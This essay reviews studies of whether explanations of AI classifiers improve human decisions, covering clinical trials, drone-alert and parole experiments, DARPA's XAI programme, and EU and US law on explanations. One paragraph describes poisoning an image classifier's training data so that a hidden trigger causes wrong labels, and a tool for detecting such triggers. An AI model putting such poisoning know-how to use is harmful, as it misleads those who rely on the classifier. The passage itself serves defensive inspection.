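People can often guess a classifier's output without understanding the classifier, because it is usually right and they know the right answer. To rule this out in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) balanced the test cases between right and wrong predictions and didn't show explanations for the cases people had to predict. Their participants, students with some training in computing or statistics, gave over 2,100 answers about classifiers of film reviews and personal records, before and after seeing explanations. Of the five methods tested, LIME gave the clearest benefit, raising participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the personal records, but it had no clear effect on the reviews. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

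Being better at predicting a model's output may not lead people to make better decisions either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 online participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its estimates. The weights were a perfectly faithful explanation because they were the model itself. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates, but they were no better at following it when that would have helped. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing and correcting large errors on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much to take in.

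### Accepting the advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested final decisions directly. More than 1,600 online workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance exam. They received advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, which improved their accuracy. Adding explanations, which in the review tasks highlighted words chosen by LIME or by a human expert, did not improve accuracy further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

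In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the review tasks. Across four kinds of explanation and two sets of reviews, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of which involved explanations. It found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

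Greater acceptance can raise accuracy without any improvement in judgement. Suppose a decision has two options and the AI is right in a share q of cases. Then

accuracy = q × share of right advice accepted + (1 − q) × share of wrong advice rejected

If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount d, accuracy changes by

d × (2q − 1)

When the AI is right 80% of the time, a ten-point rise in acceptance of its advice raises accuracy by six points, but when the AI is right only 30% of the time, the same rise lowers it by four points. A study that reports only overall accuracy therefore can't show whether people have become better at telling good advice from bad.

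### The trial with 457 clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. The trial included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant reviewed online the symptoms, examination results, laboratory tests and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For every patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

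The clinicians diagnosed the first two cases without AI and the next six with it. A sound model supplied the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased one supplied the rest. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. 231 clinicians were randomly assigned to see only the predictions, and 226 to see heat maps of the X-ray as well. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internals. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

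| AI help | Change from the 73.0% baseline (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model, heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the sound model and its heat maps. The maps added only about 1.5 points, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely.

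With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps lost 2.3 points less than those who did not, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even with the maps, clinicians did clearly worse than they had with no AI. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss without explanations was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had expected clinicians to notice the obviously misplaced heat maps and stop relying on the model.

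The students who spotted the snow had an easier job, because they knew they were judging a classifier and snow is plainly not part of a wolf. The clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, and bones are a normal part of a chest X-ray. They had to work out from a map highlighting bones that the model was estimating the patient's age. The trial was an online survey of clinicians with a median age of 34, and it can't show whether they would have noticed the bias after months of working with the same model.

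### Dermatologists and radiologists

Some later clinical studies were more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a skin cancer classifier that generates its own explanations. It learned to detect features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns, and it names and outlines the ones it finds. The study asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the classifier's predictions and 73.2% with explanations as well, though the increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

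Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the classifier by 18%. They also raised the clinicians' agreement with the classifier by 2.4 percentage points. For a classifier that is right 81% of the time, the formula for indiscriminate acceptance predicts that this increase in agreement would raise accuracy by about 1.5 points. The observed gain was 0.9 points, so there is no sign that the clinicians became better at judging the advice.

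In a second study with a more accurate classifier, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose significantly, from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The researchers suggest several reasons for the better result, including that this time they showed only the explanation in which the classifier was most confident and didn't ask the dermatologists to rate their trust and confidence after each diagnosis.

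These reasons are plausible, but the two studies may not disagree. Judging from the reported p-values, the gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so both are compatible with a true effect of one or two points. Participants in both studies also saw the explanations last, on pictures they had already diagnosed with the classifier's help. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few medical images, but showing the explanations first to half the participants would have been a stronger safeguard.

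In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a larger benefit from written explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and all of them diagnosed the same 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The other three each received a different kind of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 wrote these explanations itself, so they did not come from systematic sampling or from an analysis of its internals.

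Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate (interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw only the diagnosis. Part of the advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group was still more accurate after adjusting for this difference. But on cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the diagnosis-only group 89.6%, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

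Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. Radiologists accepted 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, whereas when GPT-4 listed five diagnoses and the first was wrong, they accepted it 63% to 80% of the time. But they accepted only 25% to 31% of wrong diagnoses given alone, so the reasoning seems to have given no extra protection. The list may have been harmful because seeing five named options makes it harder to think of others.

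### A review of 51 clinical studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had ten participants, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. The table covers studies that measured an outcome explicitly. In it, "safety" means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

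| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 5 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Preference for a method | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Researchers measured safety least often, and the results for it were the worst. In one study, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong.

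The 23 positive results for decisions also overstate the benefit of explanations, because some of them measure the benefit of having AI at all. In one low-risk study the reviewers cite, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions alone and to 88.5% with explanations added, but the second increase was not significant. In another low-risk study, 45 emergency doctors used an accurate model with Grad-CAM maps in their daily work and did not change their diagnoses. In a third, a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic performance.

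In the study that the reviewers call the most rigorous, counterfactual images did better than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not experts. None of the 51 studies had more than 118 participants, so the larger JAMA trial can't be among them.

### Drone alerts and parole decisions

Studies outside medicine show the same tension between accuracy and overreliance. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to check alerts about cyberattacks on drones. Participants needed experience with AI or machine learning, but not with drones. Each person judged 20 alerts before and after seeing their group's help. One group saw only the detector's verdict. Another also had a dashboard with SHAP values, partial dependence curves, counterfactuals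 and a what-if tool for testing changes to the input. The last group could ask a language model questions about the same material. The SHAP values came from the detector's decision trees, while partial dependence and the what-if tool only need queries to the detector.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first judgement, detector right: switched | 35% | 50% | 48% |
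| Right first judgement, detector wrong: kept it | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The researchers chose the alerts so that the detector was right on 14 of the 20. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, about the same as people with the conversational tool. They rated it slightly more useful than the dashboard, at 4.10 against 3.90, but when using it they almost always abandoned a correct judgement if the detector disagreed. That finding comes from at most six alerts per person, and the test statistics for reliance look too large for a sample of 57, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

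Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, studied a different kind of explanation, a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. They asked 48 Americans without professional expertise to decide whether to grant parole to people in altered records from the COMPAS data. Each participant made decisions alone, with AI advice, and with both advice and the chart. The researchers simulated the advice and drew the charts from random numbers, so neither was based on sampling a real classifier or examining its internals. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates fell from 26.6 points alone to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with both. The gap between men and women fell similarly.

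The improvement in fairness that Daish and colleagues attribute to the charts could largely come from the number of decisions participants made, which was 8 alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. Someone who is right 60% of the time, whatever the candidate's race, will still do better on one group by luck, and this gap in accuracy shrinks as decisions accumulate. With 4, 8 and 16 candidates in each group, the expected gap is about 27, 19 and 14 percentage points, so an unbiased participant would have shown most of the reported improvement. The researchers write that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but this calculation suggests that the effect is large. A fair comparison would use the same number of decisions in each condition.

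### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is how much the explanation can add to what a person already knows. Guo and colleagues define this by imagining a perfectly rational decision-maker:

theoretical value = best score using all the case's features − best score using none of them

complementary value = best score using all the features − best score using only the person's unaided decisions

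behavioural value = people's actual score with the explanation − their actual score without it

They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for a perfectly rational decision-maker, who has already used all the information in the case. An explanation computed from the case and the prediction can therefore help only people who have missed something.

Suppose again that the patients who need a doctor are exactly those with low oxygen. Never calling a doctor is right for 80% of patients, and using all the features is right for 100%, so the theoretical value is 20 points. A nurse who simply follows the alarm is right for 94%, so the complementary value is six points. An explanation such as "silent despite low oxygen, because the scanner was fixed and the patient is under 70" could help a nurse gain those six points, but a nurse who already checks the oxygen monitor would gain nothing from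 it.

Bansal's explanations did so little partly because people can already tell whether a review is positive. Detecting fake hotel reviews is much harder, and people without help were right only 51.1% of the time in data from Lai and Tan (2019). In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, highlighting words with LIME added ten percentage points to the accuracy of people who already had the AI's prediction, showing similar reviews added eight, and highlighting random words added seven. Random highlights contain no information about the classifier, so much of the benefit probably came from people accepting more advice from an AI that was better at the task than they were. The result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness.

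The effort of checking an explanation also matters. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this effort against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a fallible AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. Anyone can check a marked path through a maze by seeing whether it hits a wall, but to check a heat map of a chest X-ray, a clinician has to read the X-ray, which is most of the original task.

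Guo and colleagues don't accept that explanations must always make predictions easy to check. A warning that the classifier is often wrong about a certain type of patient can help a doctor decide when to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't let them verify any single prediction. For the example alarm, a nurse might find "silence is unreliable for patients under 70" more useful than a precise attribution for each patient.

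Even an informative and easily checked explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't think about it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, designing the screen so that people have to stop and think. Their designs made people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

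Researchers who still see value in explanations mostly argue for better designs. Both studies with positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review used explanations meant to prevent automatic agreement. One made the advice harder to accept without thought, and the other presented contrasting arguments, as in a court. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss. Jabbour and colleagues' result doesn't refute these proposals, because their heat maps gave clinicians no arguments against the prediction and no explanation of what the highlighted areas meant.

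### Judging before seeing the advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and the AI judge each case independently, instead of the person judging the AI's advice. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The paper simulates this procedure with data from ten earlier experiments, covering over 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake news. In the simulation, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in two and lost in three. These 16 comparisons reused the data on book, beer and hotel reviews and the data from Chanda's 2024 study, so they are not independent evidence about explanations.

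The procedure works because people are stubborn. When their first judgement conflicted with correct advice, they switched only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = h × q + h × [h × (1 − q) + (1 − h) × q]

With h at 70% and q at 80%, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time, more often than either the person or the AI alone. If h is 51%, accuracy falls to 66%, far below the AI's 80%. This is consistent with the three losses, which all came from the hotel reviews.

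Berger and colleagues' procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did worse than ordinary advice by 11.9 points, because people given ordinary advice usually kept a correct view they had already formed. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It would offer less protection against a model like the biased ones in the JAMA trial.

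But for the example alarm, the procedure would catch the most worrying error. A nurse who looks at a 50-year-old with low oxygen before checking the alarm would want to call a doctor. If the scan came from a fixed scanner, the alarm would be silent, and the disagreement between nurse and alarm would bring in a second nurse, even if nobody knew why the alarm had not sounded.

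## Using explanations in high-stakes work

Most experiments show operators an explanation with each prediction, when operators have the least time to study it. Explanations can also help an organisation decide whether to adopt a classifier, train staff to use it, and investigate it after something goes wrong.

### Before, during and after a decision

Before adopting a classifier, a buyer wants to know whether it relies on something it shouldn't. In a report for the US Navy, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) retell a well-known case. Researchers wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit, and one of their models, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthma actually raises the risk, but the hospitals in the data had admitted asthma patients immediately,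 some straight to intensive care, and this extra treatment had improved their results. A neural network was more accurate, but doctors rejected it because they couldn't understand its recommendations.

A global surrogate or an effect curve could expose the same pattern in a network, but only someone with medical knowledge would recognise it as dangerous. Explanations of single cases are less useful at this stage, because they seldom reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspects. It is better to ask the staff what might mislead the classifier, such as the department or the patient's position, and then test the effect of each.

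Operators in training need a global picture of where the classifier fails. A short list of the groups with the highest error rates, with an example of each, is more useful to them than a complete copy of the classifier's logic.

An operator making a decision needs an explanation that is short and easy to check. This could be a sufficient rule whose conditions the operator can confirm at a glance, or a warning that the classifier is often wrong about similar cases. A chart of 20 attributions is too much to check while making the decision.

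After an incident, an investigator can rerun the classifier on the same input and then on altered versions of it. This requires the exact input, software version and settings, so the organisation has to store them beforehand. If the rerun gives a different output, the stored record is incomplete or someone has changed the software. If the output is the same, the investigator can change the suspect features one at a time and then together, as in a search for counterfactuals.

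Replaying an incident shows only what the classifier did. In 2009 a Washington metro train hit a stationary train, killing nine people. Kroll and Berzins report that an alarm had already warned dispatchers of the faulty track circuit, but the dispatchers were receiving about 8,000 such alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. A replay would have shown that the alarm worked, but not how many others the dispatchers were receiving.

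### What to tell staff about the alarm

Suppose the hospital has discovered that the type of scanner affects the example alarm, and that the patients who need a doctor are again exactly those with low oxygen. A notice to staff should begin with what to do: "Call a doctor for every patient with low oxygen, even if the alarm is silent. The alarm misses patients aged 70 or under whose scan came from a fixed scanner." The notice can omit the formula and the Shapley shares, which are for the engineers.

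This notice should be temporary. The alarm misses 6% of patients, or 3,000 a year in a hospital that scans 50,000. Staff who remember the notice nine times out of ten will still miss 300 of them, and a nurse who always remembers it gets no further benefit from the alarm.

Correcting the classifier protects patients even if staff forget the notice, but removing only the scanner term would make things worse. Every patient aged 70 or under with low oxygen would then score 0.5, below the threshold of 0.55, so the alarm would miss 12% of patients. The hospital also has to lower the threshold, for example to 0.45, so that the alarm sounds for everyone with low oxygen and nobody else. Lowering the threshold alone would also correct the labels, but portable scans would still raise the score, which matters if staff use the score to decide whom to see first. If the supplier refuses to change anything,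 the hospital can add its own rule that calls a doctor whenever oxygen is low.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015, invited proposals in August 2016 and began work in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the programme as intended for people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of the system's recommendations to pursue. The programme aimed to help these users understand the system, manage it and trust it appropriately, which includes knowing when to doubt it.

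Eleven teams worked on methods and a twelfth on the psychology of explanation. DARPA had three strategies in mind. The first was to modify neural networks so that they learned more explainable features, and the second was to build models that were readable from the start. The third, *model induction*, was to experiment on any model as a black box and infer an approximate, readable model from its behaviour. Gunning and Aha's example is LIME, though TREPAN had done this 20 years earlier.

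Each team was to compare users who had full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, or a standard system that could not produce explanations. The measures included satisfaction, task performance, appropriate trust and the accuracy of users' mental models, such as whether they could predict the system's next action. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, roughly 1,900 of them under supervision.

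When the programme ended in 2021, its managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They still regarded user studies as the best way to test an explanation, and wanted better ways to measure how effective it was. The psychology team produced only descriptive models of how people explain things, not the computational model the managers had hoped for. The managers also found some evidence against their assumption that more accurate models would be harder to explain, since training a network to produce explanations can improve its predictions.

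*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the programme's last manager, lists lessons from the user studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Later research supports these points. Turek also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. This is harder to accept as a general rule after the JAMA trial, in which heat maps gave clinicians little protection from biased models.

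One of the programme's more practical results was a tool, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, for inspecting a classifier before adopting it. An attacker can poison a classifier's training data so that a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the picture, makes it give the wrong label. The tool generates altered images from which a person can guess the trigger and then test the guess on the classifier. According to Turek, people using the tool did better in 2020 than the automated detectors of the time. They didn't need to find the exact trigger, because approximate ones also caused wrong labels. That makes detection easier, but it also lets people other than the original attacker exploit the classifier.

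### Fast decisions in defence

In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the defence company Raytheon consider analysts who use AI to find aircraft in satellite images. The analysts have to verify each target quickly and know when to override the AI. The researchers give a good reason to explain such systems from queries alone. The classifiers may come from several suppliers, may be secret and will keep changing, so a method that depends on one network's internals would need constant maintenance.

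They also argue that LIME and SHAP suit these analysts poorly, because an analyst given a map of important pixels must still work out what the pixels mean. Analysts think in terms of engines, wings and tail fins. Some methods measure how much a classifier relies on such concepts, but the best-known, TCAV, needs human-labelled examples and access to the network's internal state.

One prototype trains a second network on the black box's inputs and outputs, then applies Grad-CAM to that network. This doesn't require access to the black box's internals, but the map shows what the second network responds to, so the analyst should check it by covering the highlighted region and querying the original classifier.

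Speed also limits the choice of method. If a classifier takes 20 milliseconds per image and handles one at a time, the 8,000 masks that RISE used for one network would take 160 seconds, and LIME's 1,000 copies would take 20 seconds. Checking one specific change takes a single query. When operators have to decide in seconds, most of the analysis therefore has to be done beforehand and given to them as training or a simple warning.

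Kroll and Berzins doubt that explanations address the main problem. They write that difficulties in understanding a system's actions are "rarely issues of explainability or inscrutability" and depend more on how well the system fits into people's work. Supervising a machine is monotonous, so attention drifts, and people who no longer do a task themselves lose the skill they need to take over. Operators can also be mistaken about what state the machine is in. Before the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, killing ten people, its crew tried to slow down without realising that the controls for its two propellers were not linked, and turned the ship instead. An explanation of an algorithm's output would not have helped them, though a clearer display of the controls might have.

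They recommend testing the training, the displays and the ways of recovering from failure, keeping false alarms rare enough that people still respond, and having a backup for when the AI fails. This seems the right order of priorities for an operator with seconds to act. Explanations matter more to the people who choose and test the system.

### Teaching people when to override

One remedy might be to warn people about a classifier's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered study of 418 British adults without medical expertise. Each participant rated a skin cancer classifier's predictions on 15 pictures. Beside each picture they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a heat map computed from the network's internals.

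The introduction came in five versions. One had no examples, and three showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. The fifth also warned that small changes to the picture, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the output. The researchers compared participants' ratings with measures of the classifier's actual performance, such as its accuracy on the pictures they had seen.

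The kind of example made no reliable difference. Compared with the version without examples, the warning changed how well participants' ratings of individual predictions matched performance, but only on some performance measures. It had no clear effect on participants' general trust in the system after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were to begin with. Participants' ratings also did not become better calibrated over the 15 pictures, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were correct.

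Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Participants received one of five sets of pictures, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the classifier's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. But much of this difference could come from how the gap is calculated. If everyone gave a rating of 70% regardless of what they saw, people whose set had 70% correct predictions would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose set had 60% would be ten points too trusting. The set would then explain all the variation in the gap, even though the pictures had not affected anyone's rating. The set explained only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction explained 5%.

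More specific lessons with feedback look more promising. Hussein Mozannar, David Sontag and colleagues at MIT developed a method that finds regions of the data where people rely on an AI too much or too little, and describes each region in plain language. People then practise on examples and learn whether they were right to follow the AI. This training improved accuracy by about 5% in a 2023 experiment on spotting traffic lights in blurred road scenes. It gave no clear benefit on general knowledge questions, where people worked with a chatbot that already explained its answers. In an earlier experiment by the same group, performance improved among the people who drew the right lessons from the training, though they may just have been more attentive.

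"Small changes can alter the output" is true of every case, so it gives users no reason to treat one prediction differently from another. Users can learn when to change their behaviour from a lesson about the kinds of input on which the classifier fails. To write that lesson, an organisation needs cases with known outcomes as well as queries to the classifier.

### What European law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to explanations. The table lists them alongside Europe's data protection law (the GDPR) and the American rule on credit refusals, all as of December 2026.

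| Rule | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | supplier | information that lets the buyer interpret the output and use it properly | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | mainly the supplier | a design that lets people understand the system's limits and override it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | organisation using the system | an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
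| GDPR, right of access | organisation controlling the data | meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | May 2018 |
| US Regulation B | lender | the specific main reasons for refusing credit | already in force |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14, which were due to apply in August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also softened a duty that already applies, so organisations now have to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

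Article 86 may have little effect yet, even though it was not postponed. It covers only systems on the list of high-risk uses, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. If the exemption is read literally, it also exempts systems from Article 86.

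Sampled explanations can help with all three duties but do not fully meet any of them. Under Article 13, a supplier could use queries to describe what affects the system's output, if it states which inputs it sampled, but buyers also need accuracy figures. Article 14 concerns people's ability to oversee the system, including their awareness that they may rely on it too much. An explanation that makes them agree with the system more often, as happened in several of the experiments on operators, could weaken that oversight.

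An organisation that bought its classifier may only be able to query it when it has to explain a decision under Article 86. A sufficient rule or counterfactual that the organisation has checked could supply some of the main elements of the decision. But the person affected is also entitled to know what role the AI played, and querying the classifier can't show whether the official who signed the decision thought about the case or just accepted the output.

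Whether the GDPR requires explanations of automated decisions was disputed for years. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), one side argued that the law mentions an explanation only in its preamble, which isn't binding. Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the law's binding rights, taken together, required explanation in practice. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question for automated credit assessments on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

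The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a description of every step would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

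Counterfactuals fit this ruling well, because a company can find one by querying the classifier and confirm it with one more query. The words "actually applied" are harder for other methods to satisfy. A surrogate that gives the wrong answer for this customer would fail, and so might Shapley values with conditional filling-in, which can give a share to information the classifier never used. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which discusses credit scoring, raises a similar concern that an explanation may not match how the system reached its result. Its title calls for "justifiable" AI instead. An accurate counterfactual can still leave open whether the lender had a good reason to refuse.

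### Reasons for refusing credit in America

American lenders must give an applicant the specific main reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. This applies even if the lender bought the model from someone else. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough.

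The official commentary on the rule suggests two ways to pick the reasons from a credit score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. These are two baselines, and they can give different answers. Suppose the pass mark is 65 points:

| | Income | Payment history | Total |
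|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 42 | 67 |

The main reason is income when the comparison is with all applicants (a shortfall of 15 points), but payment history when it is with those who just passed (a shortfall of 12). For a score that adds up points, each shortfall equals the Shapley share against the same baseline, with the sign reversed. The commentary allows either method, or another that gives similar results, so attributions can in principle satisfy the rule.

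The second baseline is more helpful to an applicant who wants to pass next time. If the model combines factors in more complicated ways, the lender also has to check that the reasons are true of this applicant, for example by improving the named factors and querying the model again.

### Readable models from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on a black box, even one with explanations, if a readable model performs as well. She reasoned that an explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. She also called the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for records with meaningful features. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, using age, sex and number of past offences, that predicted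 rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

The first part of this argument applies to global surrogates but not to every explanation. If an investigator changes one input, resubmits the case and reports that the label changed, that report is exact. Rudin's point about accuracy is stronger. DARPA's programme had illustrated the trade-off with a chart that ranked neural networks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, but Gunning and Aha themselves call the chart notional. Kroll and Berzins report that, in the pneumonia case, researchers later built models that performed about as well as the neural network and were much easier to question.

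Readable models are sometimes less accurate, as in Eshbaugh's test on insurance costs, where the network predicted better than a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The only way to find out how much accuracy a readable model would lose in a particular job is to build both kinds of model and compare them on the same cases. A buyer can reasonably require the supplier to do this, because a supplier who has never tried a readable model can't know that the black box is needed.

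Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and language. People couldn't make sense of a rule about single pixels. Her group has built image classifiers that justify a label by matching parts of a picture to parts of training pictures, but a neural network still calculates the matches, so users can see which parts it matched but not why. For free text, no readable model comes close to what language models can do.

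Many organisations also have no say in how their classifier works. A hospital that buys a scanner may get the classifier with it, and the analysts in Stramandinoli and colleagues' example use whatever their suppliers provide. Sampling may be their only option until the next contract, when they can ask for a readable model or access to the classifier's internals.

Readability doesn't guarantee better decisions. In an experiment on apartment prices, people who could see a model's weights were worse at catching its large errors. Kroll and Berzins add that someone can follow a decision through a large tree, question by question, without learning why the tree has that structure. Still, Rudin seems right that a readable model should be the default for decisions based on ordinary records, such as whether to grant a loan or parole. Auditors can then check the actual rule without wondering whether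 an explanation has left something out.

### Internals and performance tests

Access to a classifier's internals helps most when the important behaviour is rare. Random queries would almost never contain a planted trigger, but an engineer who can read the code may find it. Internals can also support simple warnings. The reliability score in Ventura and colleagues' study compares the network's layer responses to a new picture with its responses to training pictures, so it can flag the new picture as unfamiliar even when the classifier is confident.

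Operators often mainly want to know how frequently the classifier is right about cases like the one on the screen. Performance testing measures this directly. It can also expose a spurious feature without any explanation method, as it did in Oh and Jin's example of X-ray networks that relied on letters in the images.

Such tests can be slow because they need true outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a hospital needs at most 738 patients with confirmed diagnoses to measure the classifier's error rate for one group to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. An investigator could submit 738 queries in a few minutes, but collecting that many confirmed diagnoses in a small group might take the hospital years. In the meantime, queries can show which groups the classifier treats differently, so the hospital knows where to collect outcomes first.
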